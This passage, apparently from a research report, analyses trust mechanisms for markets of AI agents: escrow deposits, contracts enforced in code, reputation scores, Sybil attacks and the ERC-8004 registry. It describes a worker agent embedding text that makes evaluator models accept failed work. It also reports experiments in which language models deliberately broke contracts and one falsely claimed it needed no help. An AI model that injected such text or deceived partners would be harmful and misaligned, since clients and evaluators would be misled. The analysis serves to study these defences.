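$$\frac{q}{p} \le \frac{F-e}{F},$$

which doesn't contain $D$. With these numbers, the evaluator can reject honest work at most a fifth as often as it rejects fakes. Lin and Zhang's limit on false alarms in audits has the same form.

| Evaluator | Fakes rejected | Honest work rejected | Smallest deposit that deters shirking | Honest worker's average profit |
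|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax, but never rejects honest work | 5% | 0% | 150 | 2 |
| Lax and slightly unfair | 5% | 3% | 390 | −10 |
| Careful | 80% | 3% | 0.39 | 1.69 |
| Error rates of Qwen3.5 9B above | 74% | 40% | 13.50 | −7.30 |

In the last row, every answer the model didn't approve counts as rejected. The model then catches most of the poor work and only a moderate deposit is needed, but it rejects so much good work that honest workers would still lose money. A could attract them by paying more, but with the evaluator in the second row, the fee would have to double to 20 just for honest workers to break even. The careful evaluator makes a deposit almost unnecessary, so A may do better to spend the extra 10 on checking.

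A large deposit also gives the client a reason to cheat. If A evaluates the work and receives B's deposit, A can reject a good repair and collect 390 on top of its refund.

Others would require deposits from the evaluators. One proposal in the discussion of *ERC-8183* would choose evaluators at random from those who have put down a deposit, and take the deposit if they perform badly. The loss would have to exceed the gain from corruption. Sun and colleagues calculate how large a deposit that requires. If a bad repair needs $t$ approvals and each false approval costs the evaluator its deposit $b$ with probability $s$, bribing enough evaluators costs B at least $tsb$ on average. If B would gain 10 from the bribe, three approvals are needed and the chance of punishment is 10%, each deposit must be more than 33 to deter it. When the job is a matter of taste, nobody can prove that an approval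 was false, so $s$ may be close to zero and no realistic deposit would then be enough. Evaluators who lose money only for false approvals may also protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

However, B may not need to bribe anyone. It could add text to its submission that leads every model on the panel to accept a failed repair, in which case the evaluators would report honestly but be wrong. Raising their deposits from 33 to 1,000 would make bribery more expensive but would not make that text less effective.

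## Do AI agents behave better when their agreements are enforced?

Payments, deposits and penalties are useful only if agents respond to them. Researchers have tested this in simple games where software enforces any agreement the agents make.

Suppose two agents each have 1 point, which they can keep or give up. If an agent gives up its point, the other agent gets 2. Whatever the other agent does, each ends up with 1 more by keeping its point. Two selfish agents therefore both keep their points and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by both giving them up. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

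Now suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that keeps its point must pay 1.5 to the other. If both keep their points, the payments cancel out.

| What the agents do | Points without the contract (A, B) | Points with the contract (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A spends, B keeps | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A keeps, B spends | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both keep | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

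With the contract, an agent earns more by spending its point, whatever the other agent does. It gets 2 instead of 1.5 if the other spends, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. Any payment above 1 makes spending the better choice. Both agents have a reason to sign, because each can expect 2 points instead of 1. Without enforcement, a promise to pay would not change the agents' incentives, because an agent that had kept its point would also gain by breaking the promise.

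### Agents trained to use contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used the same game, with 3 subtracted from every payoff, to introduce contracts between artificial agents. Their agents learned by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, and were not language models. One agent proposes a contract with payments that depend on what happens in the game, and it takes effect only if all the others accept it.

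In one of the games, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract can transfer up to 0.2 of reward from the other agents to the cleaner for each piece of waste it removes.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, with five runs of each setup. Contracts led to higher total rewards than selfish training in every case but one, a two-agent game in which the agents rarely interfered with each other. However, ordinary training often failed in the harder games. The agents did better when they practised under random contracts before learning which ones to propose.

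The researchers also prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every stable outcome gives the highest possible total reward. The proof assumes that only one agent makes proposals and that the contract can depend on everything the agents do.

A high total can still be shared very unevenly. In the example above, A could demand a signing fee of 1 from B. Both would then spend their points, leaving A with 3 and B with 1, which is no more than B would have had without a contract.

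### Contracts compared with other ways to get cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict of interest. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and ran almost every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

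They compared unmodified games with four arrangements:

- Repetition: the same agents play again and again, and see what the others did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners each round and see the partners' recent history.
- Mediation: agents can let a third party choose for them, by a rule they know in advance.
- Contracts: each agent proposes payments for each action, the agents vote, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone signs.

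In the table, 0% is the score when everyone acts selfishly and 100% is the score when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Arrangement | Average over all models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' earlier partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 32% | not tested |
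| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The theory does not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under all four arrangements, at least when reputation includes the longer records, but that it is also stable for every agent to act selfishly. Contracts have a practical advantage because an agent needs little foresight to see that cooperation is in its interest once a good contract is in force. Under the reputation arrangements, by contrast, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no history.

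Repeated interaction between the same agents works almost as well as contracts once the weaker models have disappeared, and it needs no enforcement. But a client on an open market can't be sure of dealing only with capable agents, or of dealing with the same one again.

All the agents usually accepted the winning contract, so poor drafting caused more trouble than refusal to sign, especially in a game where one agent decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Claude's contracts made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models' contracts. The second agent gets 20 points by keeping the returns and 10 by sharing them, so a contract that deducted 8 points for keeping them would fail, because the agent would still have 12.

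Some agents also did badly under contracts that others had signed willingly. In a three-player game about contributing to a shared pot, each agent gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. With contracts, Claude averaged only 0.85, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, partly at the others' expense. Claude's results varied so much between runs that a few games may explain its low average. But Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

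### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

A contract with one payment per action is easy to enforce but can express very little. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate more detailed terms and compared contracts written as code with contracts in ordinary language.

In their game, two players cross a board of red and blue squares. Stepping on a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but they can break these promises.

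The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on 80 boards. Each model played against a copy of itself, once per board and type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. The prompts told the models to be selfish. Before the game, the players could negotiate one of three types of contract:

- Code: a list of squares for which one player pays the other's chip. The game makes the transfer automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
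- Ordinary language: the players reach a similar agreement in conversation. At each move, another language model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- Points: each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and the game transfers them at the end.

| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both players finished | Unenforced promises broken |
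|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Code | 89% | 79% | 29% |

Only the code contracts clearly helped, by replacing promises with automatic transfers, which cut the number of unenforced promises by 38%. Players still broke about three in ten of the remaining ones, so the contracts did not make them more trustworthy in general.

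Code contracts were particularly useful with an unreliable partner. On boards where both players needed help, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-30B. When Qwen3-30B moved second, it kept none of its 31 promises, and GPT-4.1 scored 0 on average. With code contracts, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 points in the same position.

Contracts in ordinary language did worst on these boards. Both players finished in only 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with code. The model that interpreted the agreements doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers found only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, though this doesn't show how often it wrongly refused one. Contracts of both types typically covered two or three of the four chips the players needed, so the players had to make further deals. They made about half as many with a contract in ordinary language as with one in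 code, often arguing that the contract already gave them what they needed.

The negotiations went wrong in several ways. In one negotiation, a copy of GPT-4.1 mistakenly offered a red chip for a blue square. The other copy noticed the mistake but falsely claimed that it could finish without help, and the first copy believed it. Haiku rejected 46% of the code contracts, although refusing is sensible for a player that can finish alone.

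Unequal bargaining power produced lopsided terms. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of the points contracts promised points to only one side. In one game, GPT-4.1 demanded 20 points for a single red chip and settled for 18. The weaker player still gained from this deal, because a player that finishes by a short route scores about 70. The stronger player negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points when GPT-4.1 could see its partner's position and 5.1 when it could not.

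### What agents do when nobody enforces the contract

The models in these two studies are no longer the strongest, but newer ones also break agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers. In a typical contract, a caterer delivers meals over several weeks and the customer pays in instalments, but nothing forces either side to comply.

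The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. To study what happens after an agreement, the researchers ran 4,860 games with contracts they had written in advance. When the partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically because it withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods.

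Difficult terms do not explain the breaches, because the models broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to comply as when they had a 55% chance. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

The original prompts told the models to maximise their own gain. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and suppliers given both additions earned much less than a simple program that kept its promises. An operator who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the other party can't see an agent's prompt.

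Instructions also affect how agents behave in other games. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that several studies found that language models, like people, reject unfairly low offers unless prompted to maximise only their own payoff. The contract experiments therefore show how agents behave under selfish instructions, and a client that doesn't know its worker can sensibly assume the worker has such instructions.

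### Enforcement when the parties disagree about quality

In *CoopEval* and in the board game, the software records every move, so nobody can dispute whether an agent cooperated. Some terms of the repair job are almost as easy to check. A contract can release 10 when all 40 tests pass, and both sides can see whether they did, but the contract enforces only what the tests measure.

A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when the judgement is unreliable. Suppose an evaluator catches an agent that keeps its point with probability $p$ and wrongly accuses one that spends it with probability $q$. If an accused agent must pay the other an amount $t$, spending is the better choice only if

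$$(p-q)\,t > 1.$$

A payment of 1.5 is enough with a perfect evaluator, but it has to be above 2.94 when the evaluator has the error rates of Qwen3.5 9B ($p = 0.74$ and $q = 0.40$).

In this game, a larger payment solves the problem at no cost on average, because both agents face the same risk of false accusation and the mistaken payments cancel out. In the repair job, the evaluator judges only B, so B's mistaken payments aren't offset and a large deposit can deter honest workers.

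There seems to be no published experiment in which artificial agents sign an enforced contract and then dispute the quality of the work. Some studies relax part of the assumption that everyone can see everything:

- In the catering game, only the supplier knows its costs and stocks, but both sides see every payment and delivery. Sajja and colleagues leave arbitration to future work.
- *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies agents that can make a costly effort to find information for a teammate, who can barely observe it. The payment rule is fixed, however, and the agents cannot dispute it.
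- Sreenivas and Larson let the worker hide its choice of model and effort, but their main analysis assumes that checking the result is free. They leave tasks without a known right answer to future research.

The board game's contracts written in ordinary language come closest, because a language model has to interpret them. But the model only decides whether an agreement covers a particular square, and that question usually has a clear answer.

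An enforceable contract can still fail if the parties can change it later. Suppose B has spent 8 on a repair that is useless to anyone but A, and A then offers 5 instead of the agreed 10. If B's alternative is a long dispute, B may accept. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One remedy is an option contract, which gives one side the right to trade on fixed terms but lets both renegotiate. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such a contract encouraged people to invest in an earlier experiment but failed to protect the investment when two language models played the game.

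## What can a reputation score tell the next client?

A worker that hopes for repeat business has a reason not to cheat its client. On an open market, though, agent A may hire agent B only once, so B has little to fear from A alone. A reputation score lets A's experience affect whether other clients hire B.

A reputation score can reveal B's ability, because it shows how often B's work turned out well, and it can deter cheating, because B has a good name to lose. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, separate these purposes and study only deterrence. A score can serve one purpose without serving the other. For example, if B is highly skilled but about to leave the market, its excellent record is accurate but gives it no reason to do the last job properly.

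### From past jobs to a number

The plain share of good jobs is misleading for new workers, since one good job gives 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and update it with each report. After $s$ good jobs and $f$ bad ones, the expected success rate is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, a worker with 7 good jobs and 1 bad one scores 0.8, and a worker with 98 good jobs and no bad ones scores 0.99.

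The same score can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A worker with 8 good jobs and no bad ones scores 0.90, and so does a worker with 89 good and 9 bad. But the standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty about a worker's true rate of good jobs, is 0.09 for the worker with 8 jobs and 0.03 for the worker with 98. A client should ask for the number of jobs as well as the score.

Jøsang and Ismail also give older reports less weight. If each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, and B does 98 good jobs and then 5 bad ones, its score falls to 0.58. With equal weights, it would still be 0.94. The disadvantage is that the reduced weights never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect worker can't score above 0.92.

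### Whose ratings count?

A report is only as good as the agent that makes it. EigenTrust, a method designed for file-sharing networks, weights each rater by the rater's own score. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, compute the scores as follows:

1. Each agent counts its good experiences with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces negative totals with zero.
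2. It divides these totals by their sum, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. Extravagant praise then brings no advantage.
3. An agent's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's current score.
4. A fixed share of all trust goes to a few agents that the system trusts from the start, such as its founders.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the scores settle.

Suppose the system trusts A from the start. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to X, and B gives all of its trust to A. X and Y belong to the same owner and praise only each other.

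| Agent | Score without step 4 | Score if A gets 20% in each round | The same, but A never praised X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| B | 0 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| X and Y together | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

Step 4 makes the score of X and Y depend on how much trust they can get from honest agents. Without it, trust flows to X and Y but never back, so they end up with all of it.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which up to 70% of the participants sent fake files whenever they could. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake, and those came mostly from honest participants' mistakes. But a bad bug fix is harder to recognize than a fake file, which users can usually spot.

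The method also assumes that agents who do honest work give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack on this assumption in which one group supplies good files and passes the trust it earns to a second group that supplies fakes. The scores are also relative, so they can rank B above its rivals but don't measure whether B's work is good enough.

### What does a good name deter?

Suppose B earns a profit $m$ on each honest job and has a probability $d$ of staying in the market for another one. If all clients stop hiring B once it cheats, B loses future profits of

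$$dm + d^2m + d^3m + \dots = \frac{dm}{1-d}.$$

B profits from honesty only if this is at least as much as it could gain by cheating once. With $m = 2$ and $d = 0.95$, that limit is 38. Faking the repair would earn B 9 instead of 2, a gain of 7, so B's reputation is enough to keep it honest.

The limit stays at 38 however large the next job is. If A offers a job on which B could gain 500 by cheating, 98 good reports on small repairs don't protect A. If B cheated, its beta score would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable jobs. If the large job counted as much as 100 small ones, the score would drop to about 0.50, which would warn later clients but wouldn't get A's money back.

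They mention an attempted fraud of this kind on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious.

### New names and many names

The limit of 38 also assumes that B can't come back under another name. Friedman and Resnick analyse a market in which anyone can get a new name for free. Players meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma and see each other's records. If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by punishing whoever had just cheated, but free names let a cheat return as a newcomer.

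Players can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if established players take advantage of newcomers at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. If 5% of players leave in each round, this treatment of newcomers reduces the average payoff by about 2.6%. Established players have to treat honest newcomers this way too, because they can't tell them from returning cheats.

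Lower starting fees would not be enough for the repair job, because if newcomers got 8 instead of 10, B could still fake every repair for a profit of 7 and change its name each time. A registration charge of 8 would work, because returning under a new name would cost B more than the 7 it gains by cheating. An honest worker that expects to earn 40 in total can afford the charge, but one that wants to do only three jobs, for a profit of 6, would stay away. Friedman and Resnick make the same objection to entry fees in general. To protect the job on which B could gain 500, the charge would have to be more than 500.

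An operator can also use many names at once. Douceur proves in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, nobody can rule this out under realistic conditions. A market could require each agent to prove that it has its own computer by solving a hard puzzle. But if the smallest honest worker has one GPU and B's operator has 1,000, the operator can pass as 1,000 workers. The market must also test all the agents at the same time, or the operator can use one machine to register any number of names in turn. Letting accepted agents vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a new agent needs three others to vouch for it, an operator with three accepted names can add as many more as it likes.

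B can raise its own score by posing as its clients. If it invents 49 clients and reports two good jobs from each, it gets the same 98 successes and the same score of 0.99 as an honest worker.

### Scores that depend on who asks

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) summarises Cheng and Friedman's 2005 result that symmetric scores cannot resist Sybil identities, but certain asymmetric ones can. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of reports, not on who made them. B's operator could invent a copy of the entire market, in which fake clients rate fake workers exactly as the real clients rate the real workers, and control the best worker in the copy. Under a symmetric score, that worker would be rated as highly as the best real one.

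An asymmetric score can start from agents that the client already trusts. In the maximum-flow method, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, like a pipe of limited capacity, and A's score for B is the most trust that could flow from A to B. If A's only connection to X and its Sybil identities has a capacity of 10, each of them can score 10 but no more. Stannat and colleagues consider the method vulnerable because 100 such identities could each win a job worth 10, and A could lose 1,000 in total.

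*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) addresses this by making each payment reserve trust capacity along a path from the client to the worker. A good or neutral report releases the capacity, and a bad one removes it permanently. In the paper's example, two connections of capacity 10 lead from honest agents to an attacker. The honest agents can't have more than 20 at risk at once, even if the attacker's identities extend 1,000 in capacity to each other.

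Losses stayed within the limit in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. But admitting a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, a large share of a 30-cent job. The design also relies on a set of honest agents to start the network. It limits A's losses but doesn't show whether B does good work.

Many other reputation systems rely on weaker protections. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, lists keeping their methods secret, avoiding high stakes and using outside information to spot malicious users, and proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee instead. A public smart contract can hardly keep its scoring method secret.

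### Complaints that clients don't make

Real clients can distort scores too. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trader deserved it, apparently because users were holding back for fear of a bad rating in return. After a mix-up, one user received a check for more than the item's price and a request not to leave a negative comment. Two studies from 2000 found that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some kinds of product, but found no clear effect from positive comments. One would expect this if buyers regard praise as routine.

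Missing complaints can make a poor worker look excellent. If half of B's 100 jobs go wrong and every unhappy client keeps quiet, B has 50 good reports and no bad ones, which gives it a score of 0.98. A market could reduce the fear of retaliation by having both sides commit to their ratings before either is revealed, but B could still offer an unhappy client a refund in return for silence.

### What changes when the worker is an AI agent?

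In one respect, a record is better evidence about an AI agent than about a person. As long as B keeps the same model, instructions and tools, it is essentially the same worker on its hundredth repair as on its first. The same assessment of ability applies to a new copy of B with the same setup.

But deterrence is weaker when an agent can be copied. A person can cheat only a few clients at a time, whereas B's operator could run 100 copies of B, accept 100 repairs at once and fake them all before the first client complains. The gain would be 700, while the future profits at stake are still 38 if B normally does one job at a time. Clients could limit the damage by refusing to hire a worker with too many unfinished jobs. AgentValve's reservations have a similar effect.

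The operator can also keep the name and change the model behind it. Suppose B earns its 98 good reports with an expensive model and then switches to one that succeeds 60% of the time. After 20 more jobs, 12 of them good, B still scores 0.925. If each new report reduces the weight of earlier ones by 10%, the score falls to about 0.62, much closer to the new model's success rate, but 8 clients have already received bad work.

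A market could attach the score to a commitment to B's model and require proofs that B still uses it. That would expose a swap, but it would also erase B's record after an honest upgrade, so the score for any one version may always rest on too few jobs. Attaching the score to B's name would preserve the record, but the score may then describe a version of B that no longer exists. The commitment would also have to cover B's instructions, because deleting a single sentence from them could make B unreliable. In the catering experiments, an instruction not to break the contract first was enough to reduce breaches sharply.

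An agent's identity may be just a private key, which its owner can sell. Friedman and Resnick cite two models of trade in names. In one, skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name a weaker sign of skill but not a worthless one. In the other, the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to stay honest until the sale. That incentive is welcome, but a buyer who plans to use B's name for a fraud worth 500 can easily outbid an honest buyer, who would pay at most about 40, the total profit it could expect to earn with the name.

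Finally, workers that share a base model may make the same mistakes, just as evaluators can. If A hires B and another worker, D, to repair the software separately, their individual scores don't show how often both will fail on the same job.

### Approvals of bad work

A score built from evaluators' verdicts measures how often they approve B's work, which may differ from how often the work is good. The table shows the score that each of three workers would approach after many jobs. The lax evaluator approves all good work and 95% of bad work. The last column uses the error rates measured for Qwen3.5 9B in the escrow experiments.

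| Share of the worker's jobs that are good | Perfect evaluator | Lax evaluator | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

Under the lax evaluator, a worker that fakes every job ends up with a score of 0.95. More jobs only make this wrong score look more reliable. An AI evaluator can still be useful for ranking, since the three workers keep their order in the last column, but A would need to know the evaluator's error rates to interpret a score of 0.58.

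Jøsang and Ismail's rule for combining reports also assumes the reports are independent. If the same model evaluates all of B's jobs, it may miss the same kind of bug each time. By the formula for panels of evaluators, 98 verdicts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about two independent ones. Two good reports give a beta score of 0.75, while 98 give 0.99.

Verdicts can be misleading even when they are correct by the specification. If B's rule about identical payments passes every client's tests, each client may report a success before its customers notice a problem.

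Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks whose results are hard to verify require either highly trusted workers or expensive oversight. Reputation therefore matters most for these tasks. But earlier clients had the same difficulty judging B's work, so the reports behind its score are also least reliable for them.

### Stakes, credentials and legal identities

One response to invented references is to weight raters by the money they lock up, so that splitting a stake among 49 names brings no advantage. This makes influence more expensive, but perhaps not by much. B could lock up 1,000, praise itself for a month and then take the money back, losing only about 4 in interest at an annual rate of 5%. The cost is much higher if raters lose their stakes for false praise, but then somebody has to establish that the praise was false.

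Credentials for particular skills address another weakness of reputation scores, which is that they mix unrelated jobs. Suppose B has done 90 translations well and 8 payment repairs, of which 4 failed. Its overall score is 0.95, but A needs its score for payment repairs, which is 0.50. An examiner could test B on such repairs and sign the result, which would help A even if B had no previous clients. But a credential is evidence of ability, and it gives B little reason to use that ability on A's job. B's operator might also use a better model for the exam than for paid work, so the credential should identify the exact version that the examiner tested.

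Linking every agent to a legal person, such as the company that operates it, improves deterrence more directly. If an operator runs 100 agents like B and clients would stop hiring all of them after one betrayal, the operator has 3,800 to lose instead of 38. A gain of 500 would no longer justify a betrayal. Renaming B or starting a new copy wouldn't help the operator avoid this loss.

Someone has to ensure that each operator has only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities, but in practice it requires a manual or in-person check, and the certifying authority must also detect and revoke lost or stolen identities. A manual check would be too much work for a single 30-cent job but reasonable for an operator whose agents do thousands of them. A company could also get several identities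 by setting up subsidiaries, so the authority would have to check who owns each one.

Operators might not have to reveal their names to clients. Friedman and Resnick propose certificates that give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter and seals it inside. An authority checks the applicant's real identity, confirms that they have no earlier certificate for that market, and signs the outside of the envelope, which copies the signature onto the letter. The authority then knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one. Clients can see the pseudonym's whole record, and a cheat can't get a second certificate. But a client that wants to sue would still need a way to identify the operator.

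## What happened when agent reputations were put on a public ledger?

Reputation scores for AI agents had a large public trial in 2026. On 29 January, a standard called ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum and soon spread to other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent under it, and almost anyone can rate one. Its authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, the wallet maker MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. One author, Davide Crapis, also co-wrote the escrow standard ERC-8183.

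### Three registries

The first draft, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, aimed to let agents from different organisations find and choose each other without any existing trust. It proposed three registries, each a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. In the version that launched, the entry is a token that its owner can sell. Ratings belong to the number, so they pass to the buyer.
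- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each one consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The reviewer can add a link to evidence, such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of particular jobs. A worker names a validator and publishes a hash of the relevant data, and the validator replies with a verdict.

De Rossi and colleagues left most of the difficult work, including calculating scores and punishing careless validators, to other services. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site adds that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise notes that a ledger makes claims about agents transparent and lasting but does not make them accurate.

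### Who registered?

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base (a cheaper network built on Ethereum). They found about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings in total.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
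| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and almost half came from transactions that registered several agents at once. One description of a trading agent appeared word for word in the files of 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

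People may leave a registration unused for reasons other than fraud, such as reserving a name. Some platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are available for hire. Even agents with a declared service may not work, since the count relies only on what is written in their files. ASPERN contacted 2,579 servers that host agents, and 683 answered.

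Registrations have kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 of them. By October, ASPERN had counted 941,317, of which 22% had a readable file. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues argue that agent A could rely on a score for agent B only under four conditions:

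1. All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few false ratings cannot move the score very far.
3. Each rating comes from a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They find that the plain average of an agent's ratings meets none of them.

The scales vary because the registry accepts almost any number under any label. Some labels record a rating out of 100, some a yes or no, and some a sum of money. If one client rates B's repair 80 out of 100 and another records that B earned 1,600 dollars, B's average is 840. Using only the ratings under one label doesn't always solve this. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" ranged from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, so some reviewers were apparently rating out of 5 and others out of 100, and a 4 could be a good rating or a very bad one.

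The wide range of permitted numbers also lets one reviewer set an agent's average to any value. If an agent has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, an attacker who wants the mean to become $\tau$ submits

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm.$$

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring its average down to zero, the attacker needs

$$v = 1{,}553 \times 0 - 1{,}552 \times 99.9 \approx -155{,}000.$$

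The contract accepts values as low as $-10^{38}$, so a long record of honest ratings offers no real protection.

Restricting the contract to values from 0 to 100 would stop this attack, but the attacker could still submit many ratings. Pulling the same agent below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero. Raising a score is usually easier, because most agents have few ratings. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

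These attacks are also cheap. The median transaction fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base, so the 171 zeros would cost about 46 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, median earnings were 70 cents, about 259 times the price of a rating. An attacker wouldn't necessarily gain those 70 cents, though, and Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether any client lost money because of a manipulated score.

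At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task to show that a real interaction had taken place. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid in another way or from a different address, but probably not most of them. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a file, so clients could hardly have found them through the registry.

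An agent's scores on different blockchains were also almost unrelated. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, so knowing one would not help a client predict the other. The labels differ between the two networks, so the scores may measure different things.

### How the study flagged Sybil reviewers

A new blockchain address needs some of that blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent this currency to each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source. For example, if address P was the first to fund Q, and Q was the first to fund R, then Q and R belong to the same group.

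The rule can link two strangers who withdraw ether from the same exchange to new addresses, because the exchange may pay both from one address. Xiong and colleagues ignored smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that pays its users' first fees could cause the same mistake. An operator could also avoid detection by funding each false reviewer from a different source.

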